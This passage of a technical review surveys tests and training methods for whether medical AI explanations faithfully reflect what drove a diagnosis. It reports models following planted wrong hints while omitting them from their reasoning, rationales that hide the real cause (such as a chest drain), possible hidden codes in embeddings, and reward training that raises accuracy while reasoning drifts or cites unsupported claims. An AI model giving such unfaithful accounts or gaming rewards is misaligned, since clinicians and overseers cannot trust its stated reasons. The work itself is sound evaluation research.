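Moll and colleagues planted cues in the input to check whether a model's explanation mentioned them. This could not show whether the model used the reasons it did give. Researchers test that by editing the written reasoning while keeping the film and the question the same. If a model writes its reasoning first and then relies on it, changing one clinical fact in the text should change the diagnosis to the one the edited text implies. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have reached it without that fact.

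The test is useful only if the text can influence the diagnosis, which it can't in a system that diagnoses first. The mammogram system built by Lee and colleagues, for example, writes "sharp lines" only after its classifier has returned "malignant". It would fail on every item, which would only confirm the order of its steps. Giving a model an edited rationale and asking for a new diagnosis doesn't solve the problem, because it shows how the model responds to that text, not how it reached the first diagnosis. The test therefore suits chain-of-thought models and explain-first designs such as Blasko's.

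### Early tests on general questions

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this kind of test with a language model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed the model's chain-of-thought in four ways:

- cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point
- inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there
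- rewording it
- replacing it with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original reasoning multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, a wrong option close to that result. The false number changed its answer, which is good evidence that the model was using the arithmetic.

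The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy over leaving it out, and rewording it made little difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from extra computing time or from a code hidden in the phrasing. Smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones, perhaps because larger models can more often answer correctly without it.

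Medical questions could fall anywhere in this range. A model may recognise an obvious pneumothorax at once, whereas a Nottingham grade requires adding up scores. Lanham and colleagues also caution that each test rules out only one way of being unfaithful, so passing one doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

### Editing one clinical fact

Basu and colleagues adapted the idea to medical images in a procedure called CoT-Mediate. They tested two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on clinicians' questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The main results cover 515 questions for LLaVA-Med and 521 for MedGemma, nearly all with yes-or-no answers.

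Here is how the procedure would treat the example film and the invented question "Is the consolidation in the right lung?"

1. The model writes "There is a consolidation in the right lower lobe" and answers "yes".
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, changes exactly one clinical fact. Here it changes "right" to "left". In other cases it might change the severity, size, location, density or diagnosis, or whether a finding is present.
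3. GPT-4o-mini gives the answer that a reader would infer from the edited text alone, which is "no".
4. The researchers return the edited text to the model with the same film and ask for the answer.
5. They classify the outcome. "No" is faithful mediation, because the answer moved to the implied value. "Yes" is decoupled, and any other answer is incoherent.

An item is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the one the model gives with its unedited reasoning. If the question had been "Does this patient have pneumonia?", moving the consolidation to the left lung would leave the answer at "yes", so the item would not count. The main measure is the Mediation Faithfulness Score:

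$$\text{MFS} = \frac{\text{number of faithful outcomes}}{\text{number of eligible items}}$$

The researchers returned the text in two ways. In one, they labelled it "Evidence" and told the model to base its answer only on that text. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally stand and let the model write only the answer. This changed the results for LLaVA-Med dramatically:

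| Model | Edit shown as outside evidence | Edit placed as the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-Med therefore looks mostly unfaithful by one method and mostly faithful by the other. Basu and colleagues consider the own-words version the stronger test, because the model can't treat the text as somebody else's claim. For MedGemma, the two methods differed by only 4.9 points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 9.3) on the items eligible for both.

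#### Ruling out other explanations

A model might change its answer because it defers to any text it receives, because the new wording confuses it, or because it ignores the image. The researchers ran controls for all three, using the version that presents the text as evidence. Showing a model its own unedited reasoning in this way already changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, so they measured further changes from that point:

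| Text shown as evidence | LLaVA-Med answers changed | MedGemma answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| One fact edited | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| One fact edited, no instruction to rely on the text | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| One fact edited, grey image instead of the scan | 38.7% | 68.3% |

Rewording the rationale had little effect, so the models were responding to the facts in it. Removing the instruction made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but it eliminated about a sixth of MedGemma's changes, which suggests that those changes resulted from following the instruction.

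MedGemma followed the edited text more often when it had no scan, so the scan must sometimes have prevented the edits from changing its answer. Removing the scan made LLaVA-Med's answers change only slightly more often. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that LLaVA-Med kept using the scan, but it could equally mean that the scan had little influence even when it was present.

They also gave the models identical text under different labels, without the instruction to rely on it. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 34.3% of the time when the label was "Evidence", about 24% when it was a senior radiologist's or a medical student's note, and only 16.0% when it was "Your own earlier finding". The label made little difference to MedGemma, though it adopted the answer slightly less often from the student's note than from the senior radiologist's. Telling LLaVA-Med that it wrote a text therefore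 has a very different effect from putting the text where its own output would be.

#### Left, right and other facts

The score also depends on which fact changes. These are the results with the edit placed as the model's own words, with the number of eligible items in brackets:

| Fact changed | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence of a finding | 86.0% (285) | 74.3% (171) |
| Size | 72.5% (40) | 63.5% (63) |
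| Severity | 66.7% (9) | 50.0% (12) |
| Diagnosis | 65.4% (26) | 56.2% (16) |
| Location | 54.5% (22) | 42.1% (38) |
| Density | 47.1% (17) | 38.5% (52) |
| Left or right | 17.2% (29) | 47.4% (38) |

Basu and colleagues report that both models followed edits of left and right least often. Their results support this for LLaVA-Med under both methods, but for MedGemma only when the edited text was presented as evidence (26.3%). When the text was presented as MedGemma's own words, the model followed edits of density and location even less often. Most of these groups are small. LLaVA-Med's 17.2%, for example, is five items out of 29.

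A model that ignores an edited side may be working correctly. If the rationale is changed to "left" but the film shows the finding on the right, a clinician would want the model to answer "right". But the model may instead handle left and right badly, which would be dangerous before an operation. Repeating the side edits with a grey image would help to separate these explanations, because the model could no longer take the side from the film.

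Edits that change whether a finding is present raise the overall scores, because they are the easiest for the models to follow and make up more than half of LLaVA-Med's eligible items. For example, one of LLaVA-Med's texts contains the sentence "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing this sentence gives the model the opposite answer. Without the presence edits, the scores fall to about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma.

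LLaVA-Med's reasoning was also short, averaging 10.7 words. The model didn't write it in a separate block before the answer, so the researchers extracted it from the model's response. The 73.5% result therefore shows that LLaVA-Med will use such reasoning when it is placed before the answer, but not that the model relied on it for its original answer. GPT-4o-mini made the edits, counted the changes and supplied the implied answers, and no experts validated its work.

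### Three probes of closed models

Outside researchers can't easily insert text into a commercial model's reasoning. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used less direct probes on three closed models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the same 100 text-only medical exam questions.

#### Removing a quoted fact

Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed, and only 10% to 12% of steps were causal.

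In their October 2026 review, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo identified this as the only clinical study of its kind and described it as removing reasoning steps. But the printed prompts show that the researchers deleted text from the question, and the model then reasoned from scratch. The test is therefore closer to Bolla and colleagues' removal of cited concepts than to CoT-Mediate, and it has the same difficulty with redundant clues.

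In one printed case, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but they left the next sentence, in which the baby has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". A model could therefore rely heavily on the infections and still give the same answer after the edit.

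Removing steps did slightly more harm than good, as accuracy fell for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude instead that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, a removal corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones, but there were only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Each round of removals therefore corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6, which fits the fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%.

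#### Moving the right answer

The researchers next tested whether the order of the options influenced the models. They put three solved examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer. When the correct answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned the position.

Afolabi and colleagues consider this effect minimal. But Gemini got 80% right when the correct answer was B and 97% right when it wasn't. It may have been avoiding B after seeing it three times. If so, its explanations left out something that influenced its answers.

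#### Adding a hint

The last probe added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was wrong, it had a large effect:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so mentioning it did not make the answers safer. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it. A simple word search detected the mentions and would have missed subtle ones, so Claude may have mentioned the hints more often than reported. A model that tends to follow instructions is also unusually likely to follow an explicit statement that a given answer is correct, and a clinical note would rarely contain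 one.

### The dispute over chain-of-thought as explanation

Findings like these have led to an argument about whether chain-of-thought counts as an explanation at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that it doesn't unless researchers verify it separately. Their argument has been circulating since 2025. They set four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a stated step should affect the answer.
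- **Causal dependence:** the answer should come from the stated reasoning and not from some other factor.
- **Completeness:** the text should include every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning should follow proper standards, such as logic. They treat this condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

One example from Barez and colleagues is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combined a rough estimate from memorised patterns with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches are likely to persist, because a language model computes along many paths at once and a sentence can describe only one at a time.

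They also surveyed 1,000 papers that used chain-of-thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%), the central claims depended on the chain-of-thought accurately describing the model's computation, compared with 21.7% of all the papers. GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, and the researchers checked the medical ones further.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that explanations that omit a planted hint are incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. They ran other tests on explanations that had failed a hint test. Replacing the entire reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one small model, at least half of the explanations they could test in this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This standard is lenient, because an explanation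 needed only one such step to pass.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can influence the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with a hint and $c_h$ the reasoning the model then writes, which doesn't mention the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

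$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose $p(x,c)$ is 0.10. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning written with the hint present raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this invented example, the hint has more influence through the reasoning than it has directly.

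When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of general questions, and for some models and tasks it was larger than the direct effect. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect usually dominated.

This is good evidence that the text can affect the model's answer even when it never mentions the hint. It doesn't show that the text reveals why the model wrote it. If a hint makes a model write a one-sided argument, and that argument then changes the model's answer, the indirect effect will be large, but a reader still won't learn about the hint.

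The two sides agree on more than a reader would expect from their titles. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chain-of-thought is faithful, and they also recommend using several tests. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem and that a faithful text need not list every computation. The main disagreement is over whether it must include every important cause, as Barez and colleagues require. In medicine, Barez and colleagues have the stronger case. If a chest drain decided the diagnosis, a clinician needs to know that, whether leaving it out is called unfaithful or merely incomplete.

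### Why the tests disagree

The headline figures seem impossible to reconcile:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | Deleted one quoted fact from the question | 10–12% of deletions changed the answer |
| Basu and colleagues | Altered one fact in the reasoning and placed it as the model's own words | 62–74% of answers changed as implied |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Replaced all the reasoning with dots, where it had omitted an influential hint | Up to 60% of answers changed in small models |

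Much of the gap comes from the design of the tests. When a fact is deleted, the model can still rely on the rest of the case, whereas an altered fact points to another answer. CoT-Mediate also counts only edits that should change the answer, and it does not let the model reason further before answering. The deletion study counts every quoted step, including minor ones. A model could therefore score 10% on one test and 70% on the other while reasoning the same way.

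An edit can also produce text that the model would never have written. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change because the text is unusual rather than because the fact mattered. The rewording control in CoT-Mediate only partly addresses this, because an edited text may contradict the image while a reworded one does not.

The same test can give different results depending on how researchers score it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on general questions with planted hints. Their rates of acknowledging an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points across three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 responses. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

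### Where the reasoning came from

A model's answer can depend on its written reasons even if they misrepresent what it responded to in the image. In the earlier example of a film with a chest drain but no pleural line, the model responds to the drain by writing "There is a pleural line at the right apex", then uses that sentence to answer "pneumothorax". If researchers change the sentence to "There is no pleural line", the answer changes to "no pneumothorax". CoT-Mediate would count the written reasons as faithful, although the drain led to the original diagnosis.

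The edit tests the link from the text to the answer, but not the link from the image to the text. Testing the second link would require another experiment, such as erasing the drain from the image and letting the model write its reasoning again. If the new text no longer mentioned the pleural line, the drain had probably prompted the sentence. CoT-Mediate includes a check on whether the image supports the stated finding, but Basu and colleagues did not run it for the published results. This check would catch the invented pleural line, but it would miss a real line that the model mentioned only because of the drain.

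Relying on written reasoning can also make a diagnosis worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately with chain-of-thought than when answering directly, and attributed this mainly to errors in perceiving the image. A model that misreads an image and then relies on its own description will carry the mistake into the diagnosis.

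### Models that still need testing

The two small models in CoT-Mediate wrote an average of 11 and 30 words of reasoning. These studies did not test systems that write much longer arguments, such as ChestX-Reasoner for X-rays and PathReasoner-R1 for pathology slides. A model has more places to ignore an edit or recover from it in a long argument, so the results for short texts may not apply to longer ones.

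Results from general models give some reason for concern. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open models and let them continue. They counted an output as faithful if it kept a consistent position or explained any change, and if the inserted text had some effect. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the position shifted without explanation. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training sometimes made the reasoning less faithful without reducing accuracy. PathReasoner-R1 was trained in the same two stages. Only one of *RFEval*'s seven tasks was biomedical, and it involved research abstracts, not patients.

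The most capable commercial models are the hardest to test. Han and colleagues note that these models often have integrity checks, such as digital signatures, that make their reasoning difficult to edit. When the researchers supplied the altered reasoning in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing. That difference in presentation changed LLaVA-Med's score by 40 points, so a conversational test is a poor substitute. The companies that run these models are much better placed to edit the reasoning directly.

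## Training a network for faithful rationales

Perturbation tests can expose unfaithful rationales after training but can't prevent them. Some researchers therefore try to train for faithfulness by making the loss depend on the classifier's own behaviour as well as on human-written text.

A loss that promotes faithfulness should reward different rationales when the classifier relies on different evidence. For example, a classifier might detect a pneumothorax from the pleural line or from the chest drain used to treat it. Training the network to imitate radiologists can't make its rationales faithful, because it rewards the same rationale in both cases.

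WeNLEX, which Rio-Torto and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to train a network to give faithful rationales for chest X-ray diagnoses. It needs only five expert rationales for each diagnosis, rather than a reference rationale for each X-ray.

### Turning a rationale back into an image

WeNLEX trains its generator on a round trip from image to text and back:

1. The classifier, a DenseNet-121, diagnoses the film. It also predicts evidence labels such as lung opacity.
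2. For each diagnosis that the classifier marks as positive or uncertain, the generator receives the film's features, all the predictions and the name of the diagnosis. It produces an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a sentence.
3. Another network draws a grey image, 224 by 224 pixels, from each embedding.
4. The classifier processes the drawn images as if they were films.
5. The training compares the resulting features and predictions with those for the original film.

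A decoder can turn the embedding into words, but it does so only when the system is in use, not during training.

The reasoning is that a rationale that reports what the classifier extracted from a film should contain enough information to recreate the film's effect on the classifier. Given an image generated from the sentence "The consolidation in the right lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia", the classifier should predict pneumonia again and extract features similar to those from the original film.

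### Three losses

Let $\phi(x)$ be the classifier's features for the film $x$, $J$ the set of diagnoses to explain, $\hat{e}_j$ the embedding for diagnosis $j$, and $T$ the network that draws the images. The first loss is the distance between the original features and the average features of the drawn images:

$$L_{\text{recons}} = \Big\lVert \phi(x) - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\phi\big(T(\hat{e}_j)\big) \Big\rVert_2$$

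It uses the average because the features of a film with both pneumonia and a pleural effusion reflect both conditions, while each rationale covers only one.

The second loss compares predictions. If $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ the usual classification error, it has the form

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \sum_{j \in J}\ell\big(f(T(\hat{e}_j)),\ \hat{y}_j\big)$$

The target $\hat{y}_j$ consists of the classifier's own predictions for diagnosis $j$ and the evidence labels. If the classifier mistakes oedema for pneumonia, the drawn image must also lead it to predict pneumonia. WeNLEX can therefore learn from wrong diagnoses, for which no radiologist has written a rationale.

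Neither loss requires the embedding to represent a sensible sentence, so a third one compares the generated embeddings with those of the expert rationales. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections are:

$$L_{\text{plaus}} = \overline{k(\hat{e},\hat{e}')} + \overline{k(e,e')} - 2\,\overline{k(\hat{e},e)}, \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

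Here $e$ stands for an expert embedding, and each bar denotes an average over all pairs. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the generator produces the same sentence for every case of pneumonia, so the first average is 1. If the experts' sentences have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.6 to the generated one, the loss is $1 + 0.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$. If all three averages were 0.5, the loss would be 0. The generator therefore has to match the experts' variety as well as their style, but no sentence has to match a particular reference.

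Rio-Torto and colleagues also tried an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated embeddings from expert ones and the generator learns to make the two harder to distinguish. The resulting sentences were much more repetitive.

The total loss sets its own balance between the three parts:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log(1+\sigma_i^2)\right)$$

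Training adjusts each $\sigma_i$. A large value reduces the weight of that loss, while the logarithm keeps the values from growing without limit.

The classifier can stay frozen, which makes the rationales post-hoc, or it can learn together with the generator. Joint training adds the usual diagnostic error to the loss. It also uses a separate copy of the classifier for the comparisons, updated only every 1,000 steps, because a constantly changing target could make training unstable.

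### What the tests found

Rio-Torto and colleagues compared several versions of WeNLEX with a fully supervised model that they had introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Generation of Natural Language Explanations for Chest X-ray Classification* (2024) and retrained for the comparison:

| Version | Classifier's AUC | Evidence F1 | Diagnoses flipped by masking | Diagnosis guessed from the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
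| Fully supervised, trained jointly | 64.08 | 10.37 | 97.63% | 89.97% |
| Adversarial plausibility loss only | 65.13 | 4.88 | 94.72% | 71.77% |
| MMD plausibility loss only | 65.13 | 7.60 | 91.95% | 86.89% |
| MMD and reconstruction losses | 65.13 | 9.30 | 92.48% | 77.84% |
| All three losses | 65.13 | 9.40 | 91.48% | 90.46% |
| All three losses, trained jointly | 67.34 | 10.61 | 95.65% | 91.21% |

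The middle four versions explain the same frozen classifier. The first and last each explain a different one, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

The jointly trained classifier had the highest AUC, 2.21 points above the classifier trained alone. Rio-Torto and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to explain can improve diagnosis. However, they don't report how much the AUC varies across repeated runs, and joint training with the supervised generator gave a lower AUC than training the classifier alone.

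#### Masking the region that the rationale names

The masking test adapts one from *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dusek, 2024), in which people covered the part of an image that a rationale described. WeNLEX replaces the people with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model that receives the film and the rationale and draws boxes around the matching regions. The researchers then mask the boxes and run the classifier again. If the rationale names what the diagnosis depended on, the diagnosis should change.

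More than 91% of diagnoses changed for every version, including the two trained without a faithfulness loss. Adding the reconstruction loss raised the rate from 91.95% to 92.48%, which Rio-Torto and colleagues count as an improvement in faithfulness. But the difference is five or six of the 1,038 rationales, and adding the prediction loss brought the rate below 91.95%. The repetitive adversarial version had a higher rate than either, at 94.72%, and the supervised model had the highest.

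Rio-Torto and colleagues did not report a control with random masks of the same size, comparable to the control edits used in the tests with erased lesions, so these high rates are hard to interpret. A large box could flip a diagnosis just by hiding much of a lung. Subtracting the flip rate for random masks would give a more informative score. The version with all three losses would score 61 points if random masks flipped 30% of diagnoses, but less than two if they flipped 90%.

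Even a large difference would show only that the classifier relied on something in the region. A box at the top of the lung may cover both the pleural line and the end of a chest drain. If the classifier relied on the drain, masking the box could flip the diagnosis, and a rationale about the pleural line would then pass the test for faithfulness.

An experiment with plain-language rationales also suggests that the test is insensitive to the stated finding. Rio-Torto and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the expert rationales for lay readers, then trained another version on the result. This lowered the reading level from college to about tenth grade. In one example, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas", which loses the clinical meaning. Masking still flipped 91.43% of diagnoses, almost as many as before.

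Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested the classifier's internal units directly. People read a rationale and chose up to five units from a list describing what each one responds to. The researchers then switched those units off, and the probability of the predicted class fell gradually as they switched off more. Switching off units avoids the problem of unnatural images, but it depends on accurate descriptions of the units.

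#### Comparing the stated evidence with the classifier's

Rio-Torto and colleagues changed the CLEV score in two ways. The revised score compares the evidence in a rationale with the evidence that the classifier predicted, not with the radiologist's sentence, so it can also cover wrong diagnoses. It also replaces the share of exact matches with an average F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

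For each evidence label $k$, $TP_k$ is the number of rationales that include $k$ when the classifier predicted it, $FP_k$ is the number that include $k$ when the classifier did not predict it, and $FN_k$ is the number that omit $k$ when the classifier predicted it.

The faithfulness losses seem to help here, since the score rose from 7.60 to 9.40 with the classifier unchanged. But the standard deviation across repeated runs of the version with all three losses was 1.16, so this gain could partly be chance. The jointly trained version's lead over the supervised model, 10.61 against 10.37, is much too small to support a conclusion.

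All the scores are also very low on a scale of 0 to 100, which is surprising because the generator receives the classifier's evidence predictions as input and could simply repeat them. If the average covered the dataset's four evidence labels and the classifier predicted lung opacity for 80% of the rationales, a generator that always cited only lung opacity would score about 22.

A high score wouldn't prove that a rationale is faithful either. The classifier predicts lung opacity and pneumonia as separate outputs, and the first may not have influenced the second. A rationale that cites lung opacity would agree with the classifier's lung opacity output even if the pneumonia prediction came from lettering in the corner of the film.

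#### Guessing the diagnosis from the rationale

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. This test used CheXagent in place of a human observer. Its predictions matched the frozen classifier's 82.47% of the time when it was given only the X-ray. Agreement rose to 88.82% when it was also given a rationale from the version trained with all three losses, and was 90.46% with the rationale alone.

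However, a rationale that ends "compatible with pneumonia" names the diagnosis, so CheXagent's answer could match the classifier's because of that name alone. WeNLEX also generates rationales only for diagnoses that the classifier labels present or possible, so a bias in CheXagent toward answering "yes" could increase the agreement. A better test would remove the name of the diagnosis from the text and include diagnoses that the classifier labels absent.

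### How a false rationale could pass

Suppose WeNLEX explains the classifier that relies on chest drains. The prediction loss is low only if this classifier predicts a pneumothorax from the drawn image, so the image probably has to contain something that resembles a drain. The drawing network can learn to add one whenever the embedding represents a sentence about pneumothorax. The sentence "The pleural line at the right apex is consistent with pneumothorax" would then have a low loss, even though it doesn't mention the drain. Clinicians couldn't learn from it that the classifier relies on drains, because that information would be in the drawing network.

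The reconstruction loss doesn't solve this problem, because it uses features from the second of the classifier's four main blocks, and those features can include details that don't affect the diagnosis. The plausibility loss may even discourage a faithful rationale, because the experts are unlikely to have cited a drain as evidence of pneumothorax, or lettering as evidence of pneumonia, in their sentences.

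#### Could the embedding carry a hidden code?

The drawing network receives the 768 numbers, not the written words. Small changes in those numbers could carry information about the film without changing the decoded sentence. The generator and the drawing network are trained together, so training could produce such a code without anyone intending it. No loss requires the drawn image to look like a chest X-ray.

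CycleGAN, a method that converts images from one style to another and back, is a well-known precedent. Its training penalises any difference between the original image and the one converted back. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) showed that the network could avoid this penalty by hiding information about the original in a realistic-looking converted image. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the network could therefore pass the check without learning the intended conversion.

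Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report a test for a hidden code, but one would be simple. They could decode each embedding into words, turn the words back into an embedding, and generate the image from that. If the features and predictions matched the originals much less closely, the first embedding probably contained information missing from the sentence.

#### A round trip through actual words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar round trip that uses actual text, applied to language models rather than medical images. One model describes a second model's activations (its internal numbers) in words, and a third model tries to reconstruct the activations from those words alone. The first model therefore cannot pass hidden information through a sentence embedding, though it could still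 do so through its choice of words. In early experiments without initial training on readable summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

Readable text can also reconstruct the activations well while being false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one system on normal summaries and another on deliberately false ones. After further training, the systems explained 70% and 68% of the variation in the activations, respectively, but 99.3% of the second system's statements were implausible. Its reconstruction was possibly still good because its explanations usually quoted the last piece of the input correctly, which may have supplied most of the useful information. In a medical rationale, the name of the diagnosis could likewise supply enough information for good reconstruction even when the stated reason is false.

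Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the text, changing references to a rabbit to a mouse. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme the model was planning. A similar test of WeNLEX could change the stated evidence, keep the name of the diagnosis, and check whether the generated image had a different effect on the classifier.

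### Reinforcement learning and the reasoning–answer match

Chain-of-thought models often have no separate classifier whose features a rationale could be trained to match, so researchers usually try to improve their reasoning through the training reward. But rewarding only correct answers can make the reasoning less reliable. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study for the machine learning conference ICML, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed this process as Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to count objects and judge their positions in everyday images. The model earned a reward of 0.1 for the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct.

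Accuracy rose during training, but the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer less and less often. Adding misleading captions and flawed reasoning to some training questions made the model better at resisting false captions but didn't stop this decline. Results also varied considerably between runs, sometimes more than between training datasets.

The researchers then gave credit only if the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it, which kept the two consistent. But when they combined this reward with the altered questions, the model learned to rely on the captions and reasoning that happened to be correct, because following them was an easy way to earn full credit.

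Zhao and colleagues call the match between the reasoning and the answer "faithfulness", but they say it doesn't test what caused the answer. A clinician can notice when the reasoning rules out a pneumothorax and the answer reports one. If training removes such contradictions without changing what the model relies on, the rationale becomes more convincing and the fault becomes harder to detect.

The image-quality study *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites several other studies in which rewarding models for correct answers raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful or causally important.

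#### Making credit depend on evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a related problem in a model that searches medical documents before answering written questions. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or had one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

Their solution withholds credit for a correct answer unless every claim has support in the documents it cites. Leaving out two smaller terms that discourage irrelevant and excessive searches, the reward is

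$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \lambda\, r_{\text{faith}}$$

A separate language model estimates the probability that the cited text supports each claim. If every probability exceeds a threshold, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is their average; otherwise it is a fixed penalty. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. The average, 0.72, is above the threshold, but the third score is below it, so $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the penalty and even a correct answer earns no accuracy credit.

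This training reduced the rate of unsupported claims to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. It helps clinicians because they can check the supported claims against their sources. However, the reward measures whether the rationale is faithful to the documents, not whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. The model could still answer from memory and then find a document that supports the answer.

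Rewards can also tie each statement to the image. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the reward had to check the location and the finding together, because otherwise the model tended to report the same findings for different regions. *S-Chain* instead adds a training term that ties the model's attention to marked regions while it reasons. Both methods improve grounding, but a correctly located finding may still have had no influence on the diagnosis.

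#### Causal consistency in MedCausalX

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, set out to train models to reason causally. Their system, MedCausalX, first locates the anatomy $A$, then describes the abnormality $P$, and finally gives the diagnosis $Y$. For an image $I$ and a question $q$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(A \mid I,q)\;p(P \mid A,I,q)\;p(Y \mid A,P,I,q)$$

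The last term still includes the image, so the diagnosis can bypass the stated anatomy and abnormality.

The training data, CRMed, pairs correct reasoning with flawed versions. The researchers made the flawed versions by shifting or resizing the box around the anatomy, or by attaching the wrong abnormality to the right place. During supervised training, the model learns to write flawed reasoning, then a marker signaling a check, then the corrected reasoning and the answer. Further training teaches it to prefer correct reasoning to errors collected from its own output.

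Reinforcement learning follows, with equal weight for a correct answer, the right format and causal consistency. For a chain with $n$ steps, the consistency reward is

$$R_{\text{causal}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathrm{Cons}(s_i, s_{i+1})$$

The reward is the average of GPT-4o's yes-or-no scores for whether each step follows from the one before and whether the correction fixes the error. Like the text-matching rewards for pathology models, it doesn't measure what the diagnosis depended on. A chain of reasoning that moves from a pleural line to a pneumothorax could get the highest score even if the model had based its diagnosis on a chest drain.

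MedCausalX improved on MedVLM-R1, the best earlier reasoning model in the comparison. Across four sets of medical image questions, average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.2%, and the hallucination rate fell from 47.1% to 36.4%. That reduction is useful, but more than a third of the findings and other items MedCausalX named were still in neither the image nor the reference answer. Lin and colleagues also report better localisation and favourable ratings from radiologists, but these measure grounding and plausibility rather than faithfulness.

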